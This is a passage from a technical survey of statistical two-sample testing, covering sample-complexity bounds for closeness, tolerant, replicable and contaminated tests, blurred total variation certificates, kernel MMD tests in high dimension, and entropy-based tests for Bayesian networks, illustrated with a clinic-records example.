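Chan and colleagues use a theorem from Paul Valiant's *Testing Symmetric Properties of Distributions* (2007) to cover tests that use more than pairwise coincidences. Valiant notes that renaming the codes doesn't change whether two months have the same distribution, so a tester can first shuffle the names at random and keep the same guarantee. After the shuffle, the only useful information left is the fingerprint of the data, which lists how many codes occur i times in one sample and j times in the other, for each i and j.

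Comparing the distributions of two fingerprints directly is very difficult, but Valiant's theorem lets us compare moments instead. For distributions p and q and m records from each, the moment of order (r, s) is m^(r+s) Σpʳqˢ. For example, the moment of order (1, 1) is the average number of coincidences between the two samples. Valiant named it the Wishful Thinking Theorem because it justifies a simplification one might wish for, treating the counts in a fingerprint as independent Gaussian variables.

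If no value is likely to occur often in the sample and the low-order moments of two cases nearly match, no test can reliably tell the cases apart. *Generalized Uniformity Testing* (2017) gives a similar summary of the version for single distributions. In the version that Chan and colleagues use, no value may have a probability above 1/(1000m). For each moment, one divides the difference between the two cases by the square root of one plus the larger moment, which is roughly the chance variation in the corresponding count, and then by factorials, which give high orders less weight. If the results add up to less than 1/360, no test with about m samples from each distribution can distinguish the cases with probability 13/24.

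For the three groups of codes, every moment involving only one month is the same in both cases. Only the rare codes make the mixed moments differ, and the common codes make the divisors large. Chan and colleagues show that the total is small whenever m is a small enough multiple of k^(2/3)/ε^(4/3).

The theorem gives the order of growth but a poor estimate of the number of records needed. When common codes have probability 1 in 215,000, the limit of 1/(1000m) allows m to be at most 215. The random-bump calculation ruled out tests with about seventy times as many records.

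### Why infinitely many values are too many

All the bounds that depend on k grow without limit as k increases. So for any fixed m, no test can reliably tell two distributions apart once k is large enough, even if they don't overlap at all. Suppose the clinic has a billion codes and takes 1,000 records from each month. In the "same" case, both months use all the codes equally. In the "different" case, the codes are split at random into two halves and each month uses only one of them, so TV is 1.

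In either case, the chance that any code occurs twice among the 2,000 records is only about 0.2%. Without a repeat, both cases yield 2,000 distinct codes chosen at random, so any test's two error probabilities must add up to at least 0.998. More records would help with a billion codes, but the same problem would return with a large enough number of codes, so on an infinite domain no finite number of samples works for every pair of distributions. Pichler and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for detectors of tampered training data.

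### When the months are only nearly equal

So far, the only pairs of distributions the test has had to accept are exactly equal ones. Real data sets seldom come from exactly equal distributions, so as samples grow, a test of exact equality will reject nearly every pair. Suppose check-ups rise from 40% of visits in one month to 40.1% in another. The change has no practical importance, but with ten million records from each month it is more than four standard deviations, and a permutation test would almost always reject equality.

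Canonne, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *The Price of Tolerance in Distribution Testing*, note that statisticians have long criticised hypotheses of exact equality. They say the distributions might differ slightly because of imprecise measurement, contaminated data or errors in the assumed model. A tolerant test has two thresholds, ε₁ < ε₂. With probability at least 1 − δ, it must accept when the distance is at most ε₁ and reject when the distance is at least ε₂. Setting ε₁ = 0 gives the ordinary test. Canonne and colleagues measure distance in ℓ1, which is twice TV, so the formulas below change only by constant factors.

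Testing for near-equality takes many samples. Paul Valiant showed in 2007 that telling whether two distributions are at most ε₁ apart or at least ε₂ apart takes almost k samples for fixed 0 < ε₁ < ε₂. He and Gregory Valiant later found that the exact order is k/log k when ε₁ and ε₂ are constants with ε₁ = ε₂/2, even if one distribution is known. Goldreich points out that this is also a problem for testers that learn a distribution with the required property and then check that the data are close to it. The check can take k/log k samples even when there is nothing to learn.

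The following example shows where the difficulty comes from. Suppose all k codes were equally likely last month, and consider two possible versions of this month:

- Half the codes become 20% more likely and the other half 20% less likely. The TV distance from last month is 0.1.
- 2% of the codes disappear, another 2% double in probability, and the rest stay the same. The TV distance is 0.02.

A tolerant test with ε₁ = 0.02 and ε₂ = 0.1 must reject the month with many small changes and accept the month with a few large ones. In both months, two records share a code with probability 1.04/k, and three records share a code with probability 1.12/k². The months first differ in the probability that four records share a code, which is about 1.24/k³ and 1.28/k³ respectively. An ordinary test doesn't have to tell the two months apart, because it may reject both.

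More elaborate examples match more moments, so the tester needs codes that occur even more often. The lower-bound proofs use pairs of cases whose moments match up to order about log k. Valiant explains that so many samples are needed because, if a property changes only slightly when the distributions change slightly, a tester can learn nothing useful about it from codes too rare to occur repeatedly. Exact equality is an exception, because even a tiny change to one distribution makes it false.

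*Exploring the Gap between Tolerant and Non-tolerant Distribution Testing* (2021) studies how many more samples tolerant testing can need than non-tolerant testing for broad classes of properties. For identity testing with constant thresholds, tolerance raises the number of samples from √k to k/log k, which is nearly the square.

### Why ℓ2 testing avoids the cost

Chan and colleagues show that their ℓ2 test can distinguish a distance of at most ε from one of at least 2ε using on the order of √b/ε² samples, the same order as for testing exact equality. The average of their statistic is proportional to the squared ℓ2 distance, so a small difference between the months gives a small average, and the tester can set the cut-off above it.

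The two versions of this month have the same ℓ2 distance from last month, so an ℓ2 test doesn't have to distinguish them. ℓ2 distance depends on the squared differences, and pairs of records are enough to estimate those. TV distance depends on the absolute differences, which no small set of moments determines when codes are rare. But a small ℓ2 distance doesn't imply a small TV distance.

An ℓ2 test tolerates a small TV distance. If the ℓ1 distance is at most ε₂/(2√k), so is the ℓ2 distance, whereas an ℓ1 distance of ε₂ implies an ℓ2 distance of at least ε₂/√k. The early test of Batu and colleagues has a guarantee of this kind. It accepts ℓ1 distances up to the larger of ε^(4/3)/(32k^(1/3)) and ε/(4√k), where ε is the ℓ1 distance it must reject. For a million codes and a TV threshold of 0.1, this allows a TV distance of only 0.000025.

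### How the cost rises with the tolerance

Canonne and colleagues worked out what happens between exact equality and ε₁ = ε₂/2. For closeness testing, the following number of samples is enough, up to constant factors:

max{√k/ε₂², k^(2/3)/ε₂^(4/3)} + k · max{ρ, ρ²}, where ρ = ε₁/ε₂².

Their lower bound is the same except that k/log k replaces k in the second term. They expected the cost to depend on ε₁/ε₂ and were surprised to find ε₁/ε₂² instead. For a million codes and ε₂ = 0.1, the formulas give these numbers, with constants left out:

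| Tolerated distance ε₁ | ρ | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 215,000 | 215,000 |
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 223,000 | 315,000 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 288,000 | 1.2 million |
| 0.05 | 5 | 2.0 million | 25 million |

Until ε₁ reaches about 0.002, the tolerance increases the number of records needed by at most a constant factor. For identity testing, Canonne and colleagues find that the same is true of a tolerance of min{1/√k, ε₂/k^(1/4)}. In the example this is 0.001, ten times the estimate from comparing ℓ1 with ℓ2. Compared with an exact test, a manager may need several times as many records to ignore differences of one percentage point, and needs at least about ten times as many to ignore differences of five points.

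Their test uses the usual numerator (X − Y)² − X − Y but estimates each code's divisor from separate records. The divisor includes an estimate of p + q, which limits the noise from common codes, and an estimate of |p − q|, which keeps a few large differences from dominating the sum. The test doesn't need ε₁ as an input. For a given ε₂ and number of records, it achieves the best tolerance its guarantee allows.

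When ε₁ is close to ε₂, the upper bound is of order k/ε₂² samples, as many as it takes to learn the distributions. Older methods save a factor of log k in this case by using about log k moments, whereas this test uses only two. Canonne and colleagues also derive bounds for particular known reference distributions. These bounds depend on how hard the distribution is to test exactly, how hard it is to learn, and how many values carry most of its probability.

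### Getting the same answer on fresh data

A test of exact equality may give either answer when the distance is between 0 and ε, so two analysts who sample the same two months can reach opposite conclusions even though both tests meet their guarantees. A tolerant test narrows this range but doesn't remove it.

In 2022, Impagliazzo and colleagues proposed a requirement that applies to every distribution, including those in the gap. An algorithm is ρ-replicable if two runs that use the same internal random numbers, but independent samples from the same source, agree with probability at least 1 − ρ. The analysts would therefore have to share a random seed. (This ρ is unrelated to the ratio in the previous section.)

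Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues (2025), in *Replicable Distribution Testing*, give a closeness test that meets this requirement with, up to a constant factor,

k^(2/3)/(ε^(4/3)ρ^(2/3)) + √k/(ε²ρ) + 1/(ε²ρ²)

samples, where ε is a TV distance. They prove a lower bound that matches up to powers of log k and similar factors. For a million codes and ε = 0.1, the first two terms are both about 1 million when ρ = 0.1. At ρ = 0.01 the middle term is the largest, at 10 million, about fifty times the number for an ordinary test.

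The test uses a random cut-off. Suppose a statistic Z averages zero when the months are equal and well above R when they are ε apart. The analysts use their shared seed to draw a cut-off between 0 and R/2, and each compares it with a separately calculated Z. With enough records, the two values of Z differ by only a small fraction of R, so the cut-off rarely falls between them. Z here is the high-confidence statistic with four counts per code that Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and colleagues analysed in 2020. Replacing √log(1/δ) with 1/ρ in the formula for high-confidence testing gives the formula above. It is not known whether there is a general way to convert one kind of test into the other.

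Aamand, Narayanan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Structure of Replicable Hypothesis Testers*, obtained the same upper bound and a nearly matching lower bound. They also proved that one can convert any replicable test for a property that doesn't depend on the names of the values into a test that ignores those names and the order of the records, computes a fixed statistic, and compares it with a random cut-off between 0 and 1. The converted test is as accurate and replicable as the original and uses the same number of samples.

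Their lower bound uses a chain of cases that leads from equality to a distance of ε in at most 1/(300ρ) steps. For most fixed random seeds, a replicable test must almost always give the same answer at each point on the chain. If m is too small, neighbouring cases often produce the same data, so they can't have opposite answers. The test therefore gives the same answer at both ends of the chain, and is wrong at one of them. In the coin problem, neighbours are about ερ apart, so telling them apart takes on the order of 1/(ε²ρ²) tosses.

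A tester that may stop early on easy data needs fewer samples on average. For coins, Aamand and colleagues reduce the part of the sample count that depends on ρ from 1/(ε²ρ²) to 1/(ε²ρ). For testing whether a distribution is uniform, the main term that depends on ρ falls from √k/(ε²ρ) to √k/(ερ), or from 10 million to 1 million in the example with ρ = 0.01.

### When most of the records are irrelevant

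A tolerant test works only when the contamination is small compared with ε. Suppose the manager wants to compare visits by patients with a rare condition, but the records don't show who has it. If only one visit in ten is relevant, the other nine can hide any change in the relevant ones. No number of unlabelled records will solve this, but a doctor could read the files and pick out the relevant patients.

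Black and Ye (2025) formalize this in *Distribution Testing in the Presence of Arbitrarily Dominant Noise with Verification Queries*. The tester receives samples from a mixture λp + (1 − λ)q, where p is the distribution of interest, q is arbitrary contamination and λ is p's share of the mixture. For any sample, the tester can request a verification query, which reveals whether the sample came from p or q. Closeness testing involves two such mixtures, and Black and Ye assume that both have the same λ.

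The simple approach is to verify every record and run an ordinary test on the relevant ones, which multiplies the number of records by 1/λ. This is the best possible approach for estimating the bias of a coin to within ε, since every method needs on the order of 1/(ε²λ) samples and as many queries. With many codes, however, the tester can choose which records to verify. This might help because, as the random bumps suggest, a record whose code never recurs provides little evidence.

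For closeness testing, Black and Ye prove that extra samples can replace queries. For any m up to order k, their test uses on the order of

m + k^(2/3)/(ε^(4/3)λ) + 1/(ε⁴λ³) samples and k²/(m²ε⁴λ³) queries.

Doubling m therefore divides the number of queries by four. For m up to k/100, no test can improve on this query count by more than a constant factor. Testing against a known distribution takes on the order of k/(mε⁴λ²) queries, so doubling m only halves the number.

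The high powers of ε and λ limit the practical value of this exchange. Leaving out constants, for a million codes with ε = 0.1 and λ = ½, verifying everything takes about 431,000 queries, and setting m = k reduces this to 80,000. If λ is 0.1, setting m = k takes 10 million queries, more than the 2.15 million needed to verify everything.

Another of their tests uses far more data and almost no verification, with about k/(ε²λ) samples and 1/(ε²λ) queries, up to logarithmic factors. With λ = 0.1 in the example, this is a billion records and a thousand queries. The bound for coins implies that even a test with unlimited samples would need about as many queries. For identity testing, similar guarantees hold when an adversary sees the clean records and replaces up to a fraction 1 − λ of them.

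### Certifying that two distributions are similar

The tests so far give a yes-or-no answer at a chosen distance. The manager might prefer a statement such as "with 95% confidence, the TV distance is at most 0.1". A permutation test can't provide one, since it may fail to find a difference only because the sample was small. Putting an upper limit on the distance takes a great deal of data when there are finitely many codes, and is impossible for continuous measurements without assumptions.

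Hore and Barber (2026), in *Distribution-free certificate of similarity between distributions with blurred total variation distance*, study procedures that calculate an upper limit on TV and are right with probability at least 1 − α for every pair of distributions. They prove that when the data are continuous, any such procedure returns a limit of 1 with probability at least 1 − α, even if the distributions are identical. This holds for one-dimensional data and any sample size, because all the observed values are distinct and the data can't rule out that the distributions have no values in common. A rule that ignores the data and returns 1 with probability 1 − α, and 0 otherwise, does just as well.

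Lower bounds on the total variation distance (TV) are much easier to obtain. TV is at least the difference in probability for any single event, so a large difference in the share of temperatures above 38°C, for example, shows that TV is large.

Hore and Barber propose measuring TV after adding noise to each observation. The noise is a random variable from a fixed distribution, such as the standard Gaussian, multiplied by a bandwidth h. The blurred total variation distance is the TV between the two resulting distributions. If it is at most 0.1, the probability of any event defined on the blurred measurements differs by at most 0.1 between the two distributions. Blurred TV is never larger than TV, approaches it as h falls to zero, and goes to zero as h grows. For two Gaussians with standard deviation 1 and means 1 and −1, TV is 0.68. Gaussian noise with h = 1 reduces it to 0.52, and h = 3 to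 0.25.

Blurring solves the problem with continuous data because each observation now stands for a small region, and regions can overlap. The blurred TV between the two samples is on average at least as large as that between the true distributions. By McDiarmid's inequality it also stays close to its average. With m₁ and m₂ observations, the sample value plus

√((ln(1/α)/2)(1/m₁ + 1/m₂))

is therefore a valid upper limit for any pair of distributions. With 1,000 observations from each and α = 0.05, the added margin is 0.055. For a lower limit, Hore and Barber split each sample in half and subtract the blurred TV between the halves, along with a larger margin.

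These limits need no assumptions, but they can be uninformative. If h is very small, the blurred observations hardly overlap and the sample value is close to 1 even for identical distributions. If h is very large, blurred TV is close to zero for almost any pair of distributions. One way to choose h is to pool and reshuffle the two samples, so that both represent the same population, and take the smallest h at which the upper limit falls below the desired tolerance. The analyst must then either use wider limits that hold for all h at once, or choose h with half the data and calculate the limits with the other half.

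The useful range of h shrinks as the dimension grows, because observations lie farther apart. Hore and Barber prove that this affects every valid upper limit when the noise is Gaussian and the data are spread fairly evenly over a ball. If the data instead lie in a lower-dimensional subspace, blurred TV has the same value as when measured within that subspace. They also simulated 200 observations from each of two Gaussians in 20 dimensions. Blurred TV clearly separated identical distributions from different ones when nearly all the variation lay along one direction, but not when the variation extended over all 20 dimensions.

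## Continuous data and the effect of dimension

Blurring makes continuous data comparable, but it also hides any difference finer than the noise. To detect finer differences, an analyst has to assume a limit on how fine they can be, usually by assuming that the densities are smooth. Suppose the clinic records d measurements for each patient, such as temperature, pulse and blood pressure, and rescales each one to lie between 0 and 1. Each month's data then come from a probability density on a d-dimensional cube. The density's smoothness s is roughly the number of derivatives it has, with a fixed bound on their size. A ripple of width h can then be at most about h^s high, so a smooth density has no tall, narrow ripples.

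In this setting, ε usually stands for the L2 distance, the square root of the integral of the squared difference between the two densities. On the cube, the L2 distance is at least twice the total variation (TV) distance, so a test that detects every L2 distance above 0.1 also detects every TV distance above 0.05.

### Cutting space into cells

The analyst can cut the cube into cells of side h and treat each cell as one code. This gives k = h^(−d) codes, so the tests for finitely many values apply again. They cannot detect ripples narrower than h, which are at most about h^s high, so h^s must be no larger than about ε. The largest suitable side is therefore about ε^(1/s), which gives about ε^(−d/s) cells.

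An L2 distance of ε between the densities becomes an ℓ2 distance of about ε/√k between the cell probabilities. A smooth density also has an upper bound, so no cell is much more likely than the average, and the sum of squared cell probabilities is of order 1/k. The ℓ2 test of Chan and colleagues then needs on the order of √k/ε² observations from each month. Substituting the number of cells gives

m of order ε^(−2−d/(2s)).

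The k^(2/3)/ε^(4/3) term of closeness testing doesn't appear, because it comes from common codes that hide the rare ones, and here no cell is common. For the same reason, a larger archive from last month saves at most a constant factor. Estimating the whole density takes about k/ε² observations, or ε^(−2−d/s). For ε = 0.1 and s = 1, with constants left out:

| Dimension d | Cells k | Testing | Estimating the density |
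|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 316 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 10 | 10¹⁰ | 10⁷ | 10¹² |
| 100 | 10¹⁰⁰ | 10⁵² | 10¹⁰² |

Testing roughly halves the exponent, which makes ten dimensions feasible with ten million records but doesn't help in a hundred dimensions. In ten dimensions, halving ε multiplies the number of observations by 128. Smoothness can offset dimension, because d enters the formula only through d/s. Ten dimensions with s = 5 require 1,000 observations, the same number as two dimensions with s = 1.

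Arias-Castro, Pelletier and Saligrama (2016) proved in *Remember the Curse of Dimensionality* that this order is correct, extending Yuri Ingster's earlier result for one dimension. They state the result as the smallest distance detectable with m observations, which is of order m^(−2s/(4s+d)). Solving for m gives the formula above. The constants in their bounds depend on d, so the table shows how the required sample size grows but can't be used to plan a particular study.

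The test of Arias-Castro and colleagues cuts each side of the cube into m^(2/(4s+d)) intervals, rounded down, and adds up (X − Y)² over the cells, where X and Y are the two months' counts in a cell. With ten million observations from each month, ten dimensions and s = 1, each side has ten intervals. The sum differs from the ℓ2 statistic of Chan and colleagues only by 2m, the total number of observations, so the two tests are the same apart from the cut-off. Arias-Castro and colleagues derive a cut-off for their proof but recommend a permutation test in practice.

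The lower bound adapts the random-bump argument to continuous data. Last month's density is flat. This month's density has a small wave in each cell of side h, with a rise next to a dip, and a coin toss decides the wave's orientation. The smoothness assumption limits the height of the waves to about h^s, so narrow waves are hard to detect. As in the random-bump argument, m must be at least of order √k/ε², even for identity testing.

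Arias-Castro and colleagues also give a simpler example of the difficulty. The middle half of the cube, where every measurement lies between ¼ and ¾, has volume 2^(−d). In 20 dimensions that is about one millionth, so 1,000 evenly spread observations will almost certainly all miss it, and no test can detect a difference confined to it. This example somewhat overstates the problem, since a region with so little probability can't contribute much to the TV distance. The waves are a stronger example because they cover the whole cube.

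The best cell size depends on s, which the analyst rarely knows. The analyst can run the test with 2, 4, 8 and so on intervals per side, raise each cut-off slightly, and answer "different" if any sum exceeds its cut-off. Arias-Castro and colleagues show that this increases the smallest detectable distance by at most a factor of about √(log m), which is about 4 for ten million observations.

### Maximum mean discrepancy

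When data are divided into cells, temperatures of 37.49 and 37.51 may fall into different cells and count as unrelated, while 37.01 and 37.49 may share a cell and count as equal. A kernel K(x, y) avoids this by giving each pair of observations a degree of similarity. The most common choice is the Gaussian kernel, e^(−‖x−y‖²/(2h²)), which is 1 for identical observations and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The bandwidth h sets how quickly it falls.

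A kernel gives the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) an exact definition. If X and X′ are independent draws from the first distribution and Y and Y′ from the second, then

MMD² = E K(X, X′) + E K(Y, Y′) − 2 E K(X, Y),

where E stands for the average over draws. If K is 1 when two records have the same code and 0 otherwise, this is the squared ℓ2 distance, so counting coincidences is a special case of MMD. With a Gaussian kernel, and with the others that statisticians call characteristic, MMD is zero only when the distributions are equal.

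Suppose the clinic recorded temperatures of 36.5, 37.0 and 37.5 last month, and 38.0, 38.5 and 39.0 this month. With h = 1 degree, observations half a degree apart have similarity 0.88, and those one degree apart have similarity 0.61. The three pairs within each month have an average similarity of 0.79. The nine pairs across the months are between half a degree and two and a half degrees apart, and have an average similarity of 0.376. The estimate of MMD² is therefore 0.79 + 0.79 − 2 × 0.376, or about 0.83.

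This estimate is unbiased because it leaves out the comparison of each observation with itself. It averages zero when the distributions are equal, so it is often slightly negative. *Computational-Statistical Trade-off in Kernel Two-Sample Testing with Random Fourier Features* (Choi and Kim, 2026) also presents a biased version that includes the self-comparisons. Each self-comparison has similarity 1, so the biased version is never negative, and here it is 0.97.

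To judge whether 0.83 is large, the manager can compute the statistic for all 20 ways of splitting the six temperatures into two groups of three. Only the real split and the same split with the groups swapped reach 0.83, so the p-value is 2/20, or 0.1. This is the lowest p-value that six distinct temperatures can give with this statistic.

The bandwidth h affects which differences MMD² can detect. If h is much larger than the spread of the data, MMD² is approximately the squared difference between the means divided by h², and differences in spread or shape have almost no effect. If h is much smaller than the gaps between observations, almost every similarity is close to zero and the estimate depends on the few pairs that happen to be nearly equal. With h = 0.1 in the example, temperatures half a degree apart have similarity 0.000004. The estimate and its cut-off both change with h, so the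 size of the estimate means little without a cut-off calculated for the same bandwidth.

MMD is also the largest difference between a function's averages under the two distributions, among all functions whose size, as measured by the kernel, is at most 1. TV has the same form, with events instead of functions. The kernel makes it easy to find the function that best distinguishes the distributions, because its value at a point x is proportional to the average similarity of x to the first sample minus the average similarity of x to the second.

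MMD tests take a lot of computing. With 10,000 observations from each month there are about 200 million pairs, and 200 reshufflings require 201 calculations of the statistic. *A permutation-free kernel two-sample test* (Shekhar, Kim and Ramdas, 2022) splits each sample in half, compares only observations from different halves, and divides the resulting statistic by an estimate of its spread. When the distributions are equal, the result approximately follows the standard normal distribution, so the cut-off comes from a table. The test loses about a factor of √2 in power and runs hundreds of times faster.

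Choi and Kim study a different shortcut, which replaces the kernel with an average over R random waves. For any fixed R, there are infinitely many pairs of different distributions for which the test rejects equality hardly more often than it would for equal distributions, however large the samples. If R grows with the sample size at a suitable rate and the densities are smooth enough, the test is as sensitive as the full MMD test, up to a constant factor, and its computing time grows more slowly than the square of the sample size.

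### Why 1/ε² in any dimension is no contradiction

When ε is measured in MMD, about 1/ε² observations are enough in any number of dimensions. The kernel turns each observation into a function of size at most 1, and the average of m such functions is typically within about 1/√m of its expected value, however many coordinates the observations have. *Regularization vs. Convolution in Kernel-Based Hypothesis Testing* (Hagrass and Sriperumbudur, 2026) reports a recent proof by Kim and Schrab that no test can reduce this number by more than a constant factor. The 1/ε² figure appears to conflict with the 10⁵² observations in the table above.

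The two results measure the difference between distributions on different scales. Pairs of distributions at the same TV distance can have a much smaller MMD in high dimension. Take two Gaussian distributions in d dimensions, with standard deviation 1 in every direction, whose means are 1 apart. Their TV distance is 0.38 for every d, because they differ only along the line between the means. With a Gaussian kernel,

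MMD² = 2 (h²/(h² + 2))^(d/2) (1 − e^(−1/(2h² + 4))).

The table gives this value for a fixed bandwidth and for one that grows like the typical distance between observations. It also gives m, the number of observations from each distribution at which MMD² equals the standard deviation its estimate would have if the distributions were equal. A reliable test needs several times as many observations.

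| d | MMD², h = 1 | m, h = 1 | MMD², h = √d | m, h = √d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 | 4 | 0.18 | 4 |
| 10 | 0.0013 | 37 | 0.033 | 10 |
| 100 | 4 × 10⁻²⁵ | 22 million | 0.0036 | 29 |

The general guarantee of 1/MMD² is far too pessimistic here, since at d = 100 and h = 1 it gives a sample size of more than 10²⁴. The chance variation of the estimate shrinks as d grows, but more slowly than MMD². Even with the better bandwidth, MMD² falls by a factor of about 50 from d = 1 to d = 100, while TV stays the same. Arias-Castro and colleagues credit Aaditya Ramdas and his co-authors with pointing out in 2015 that popular kernel tests lose power in high dimension even for Gaussians as simple as these.

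Older papers on multivariate tests often prove that a test detects differences of order 1/√m in any dimension, where m is the sample size. Some of these tests count how often an observation's nearest neighbours come from the other sample. Arias-Castro and colleagues explain that the proofs fix the shape of the difference and shrink only its size as m grows. The claim is true for any one shape, but the constant depends on the shape. An analyst who doesn't know the shape has to allow for the worst one at each sample size, and the worst shape becomes more finely rippled as m increases. Arias-Castro and colleagues consider the fixed-shape guarantee hard to justify when both distributions are unknown, because it hides the effect of dimension.

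### Why a fixed kernel misses fine ripples

Suppose the clinic is open around the clock and last month's visits were spread evenly over the day. This month the density is 1 + a sin(2πjx), a ripple with j waves per day, where x is the time as a fraction of the day. The L2 distance between the months is a/√2 for every j. MMD² is also proportional to a², but with a weight that depends on j. For a Gaussian kernel with a bandwidth of 0.1 days, or 2.4 hours, the weight is, up to a constant factor, 0.82 for one wave per day, 0.007 for five and 0.000000003 for ten, ignoring edge effects at midnight. The ten-wave ripple therefore has an MMD² about 300 million times smaller than the one-wave ripple, even though their L2 distances from the flat density are equal.

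For a given smoothness s, the hardest ripples to detect at distance ε are about ε^(1/s) wide. As an analyst collects more data to detect smaller differences, these ripples become narrower, and any fixed kernel gives them less and less weight. An MMD test with that kernel therefore needs increasingly more samples than the best possible test.

In *Spectral Regularized Kernel Two-Sample Tests*, Hagrass, Sriperumbudur and Li (2022) measured this loss for data that need not be vectors. They break the difference between two distributions into components, and MMD² weights the i-th component by a number that shrinks as i grows. The loss depends on how fast the weights shrink and how smooth the difference is relative to the kernel. In one of their cases, the weights fall like 1/i² and the smoothness index is 1. To detect a squared distance of 0.01, in a measure equivalent to the Hellinger distance,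 the ordinary MMD test then needs at least on the order of 1,000 observations, while the best test needs on the order of 180.

Shrinking the bandwidth as the sample grows can restore the best L2 rate. Li and Yuan, and later Schrab and colleagues, proved that a bandwidth of order m^(−2/(4s+d)) achieves it. This is also the best side length for the cells, so the kernel test works much like the cell-based test, but without hard edges between cells. Shekhar and colleagues proved that their faster test also reaches the best rate if its Gaussian kernel narrows at a suitable rate.

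Spectral regularization keeps the kernel but divides each component's weight w by w + λ, where λ is a small number the analyst chooses. Components with weights well above λ then count almost equally, while those with weights far below λ still count for almost nothing. With λ = 0.001 on the scale used for the clinic's ripples, the weights for one, five and ten waves become 0.999, 0.88 and 0.000003.

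Hagrass and Sriperumbudur showed in 2026 that both repairs satisfy the same condition. The condition for capturing an L2 distance of ε is that λ lies below the kernel's weight at every frequency up to about ε^(−1/s), the frequency of the hardest ripples. For kernels of finite smoothness, they prove that the condition is also necessary, up to constants. The ordinary MMD test corresponds to a constant divisor, so it can meet the condition only if the bandwidth shrinks.

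A regularized test can use a fixed bandwidth if the kernel's weights fall slowly enough. The Laplace kernel, e^(−‖x−y‖), meets this condition because its weights fall like a power of the frequency. The Gaussian kernel's weights fall so fast that the necessary λ would be too small to use with weights estimated from the sample. Its bandwidth must therefore shrink even with regularization, at least in Hagrass and Sriperumbudur's analysis.

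Regularization has disadvantages that a shrinking bandwidth avoids. The analyst has to set aside part of the data to estimate the weights, and the computing time grows with the cube of the sample size instead of the square. With the Laplace kernel in ten dimensions, the proof gives the best rate only if s is above 3. But regularization also works for data such as graphs, where no bandwidth in the usual sense exists. Hagrass and Sriperumbudur also combine tests over a grid of bandwidths and values of λ. This removes the need to know s and loses only a factor of order log log m.

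Neither repair changes the effect of dimension. Both need ε^(−2−d/(2s)) observations, and the lower bound shows that no test can do better for smooth densities in general. Fewer observations are enough only if the analyst can assume more about the data.

### Data that fill only a few dimensions

A hundred measurements of one patient may depend on only a few underlying quantities. Arias-Castro and colleagues consider two distributions with smooth densities on the same d₀-dimensional surface inside the d-dimensional cube. The formula then holds with d₀ in place of d. For ε = 0.1 and s = 1, telling apart two distributions on a two-dimensional surface takes on the order of 1,000 observations, even if each observation has a hundred coordinates.

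The tester doesn't need to know the surface. The same count over cells works because only about h^(−d₀) cells touch the surface, and the rest are empty and contribute nothing. The right cell size depends on d₀, but the version with several cell sizes works even when d₀ is unknown. The result doesn't cover pairs of distributions on different surfaces. Arias-Castro and colleagues expect that the best tests for such pairs would have to use the geometry of the surfaces.

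### Gaussians that differ only in their means

A stronger assumption gives a much better rate. Suppose each month's observations follow a Gaussian distribution with independent coordinates, each with standard deviation 1, so that only the means can differ. Let ε now be the distance between the means. For small ε, the TV distance is about 0.4ε in any dimension.

Kim and Ramdas (2020), in *Dimension-agnostic inference using cross U-statistics*, note that with the kernel K(x, y) = x·y, the sum of the products of coordinates, MMD is the distance between the means. The unbiased estimate of MMD² therefore averages ε². When the means are equal, its standard deviation is about √(8d)/m, because the product of two independent observations has variance d. Once m is a few times √(8d)/ε², ε² is a few standard deviations, so on the order of √d/ε² observations are enough to detect the difference. In a hundred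 dimensions with ε = 1, √(8d)/ε² is 28, close to the 29 in the table for the Gaussian kernel with h = √d.

The random-bump argument shows that no test can improve on this order. Suppose last month's mean is zero, and this month's mean has coordinates ±ε/√d with signs chosen by coin tosses. The χ² divergence between the two cases is then at most e^(m²ε⁴/(2d)) − 1. A test therefore needs m to be at least about 0.86√d/ε² to keep both error probabilities at or below one third. For d = 100 and ε = 0.1, that is about 860 observations, even for a tester who knows last month's distribution exactly. Estimating the mean to within ε would take on the order of d/ε² observations, or 10,000 in this example.

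High dimension also makes the cut-off harder to set. When the two distributions are equal, many standard statistics approach one limiting distribution if d stays fixed as the sample grows and another if d grows too. Kim and Ramdas ask which one an analyst with 100 observations in 20 dimensions should use. They avoid the choice by using half the data to estimate the direction in which a mean differs from zero, then projecting the other half onto it. The projected data are one-dimensional, so the normal approximation holds regardless of d, and the test loses only a factor of about √2 compared with the best tests for a particular regime. Shekhar and colleagues later extended this idea to their MMD test.

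All of this assumes that only the means can differ. If one month's measurements become more variable while their means stay the same, the MMD with the kernel x·y is zero, and more data won't help detect the change.

### Bayesian networks and the entropy test

High-dimensional data can also be discrete. A form with 100 yes-or-no questions has 2¹⁰⁰ possible answers, and the general closeness formula gives a sample size of about 2.5 × 10²¹ forms for a TV distance of ε = 0.1. A Bayesian network reduces the number of possible distributions by assuming that each answer depends directly on only a few others. In the network, each variable has arrows into it from the variables that directly affect it, and the arrows form no loops. If r is the largest number of arrows into any variable, each variable needs at most 2^r probabilities, one for each combination of values of the variables with arrows into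 it.

Canonne, Scarlett and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Equivalence Testing*, give what they believe to be the first closeness test for such networks that doesn't learn both distributions in full. It works even if the analyst doesn't know the arrows and they differ between the two months. For d variables it needs about

min{2^(3r/4) d/ε², 2^(2r/3) d^(4/3)/ε^(8/3)} + d²/ε⁴

observations, leaving out logarithmic factors. The test starts by comparing the entropies of small groups of variables. The entropy of a distribution is the average of log(1/p), where p is the probability of the value that occurs, and it measures how spread out the distribution is. If all groups of up to r + 1 variables have similar entropies in the two months, the two networks must have nearly the same structure. The test can then check the distributions group by group.

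For the 100-question form, with r = 2 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives about 100 million observations, almost all from the last term, d²/ε⁴. According to Canonne and colleagues, an earlier test by Daskalakis and Pan avoids that term when the two networks are known to share the same arrows. That test would need about 28,000 observations here.

Learning both networks would take only about 40,000 observations here, far fewer than the new test, but the computing time for learning grows exponentially with the number of variables. The new test's running time is about d^(r+1) times the number of observations, which is feasible for small r. The test needs fewer observations than learning only when 2^r is well above d/ε², or 10,000 in the example. At r = 20 it needs about 430 million, compared with 10 billion for learning, but it would take about 100²¹ steps per observation, which is infeasible. So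 in this example, no value of r lets the test save both observations and computing time.

The entropy comparison is a two-sample problem of its own. The test must answer "same" if the distributions are equal and "different" if their entropies differ by at least ε, and it may answer either way for unequal distributions with similar entropies. Swapping the percentages of check-ups and infections, for example, changes the clinic's distribution but not its entropy. For k values, Canonne and colleagues find that the number of observations needed is, up to logarithmic factors,

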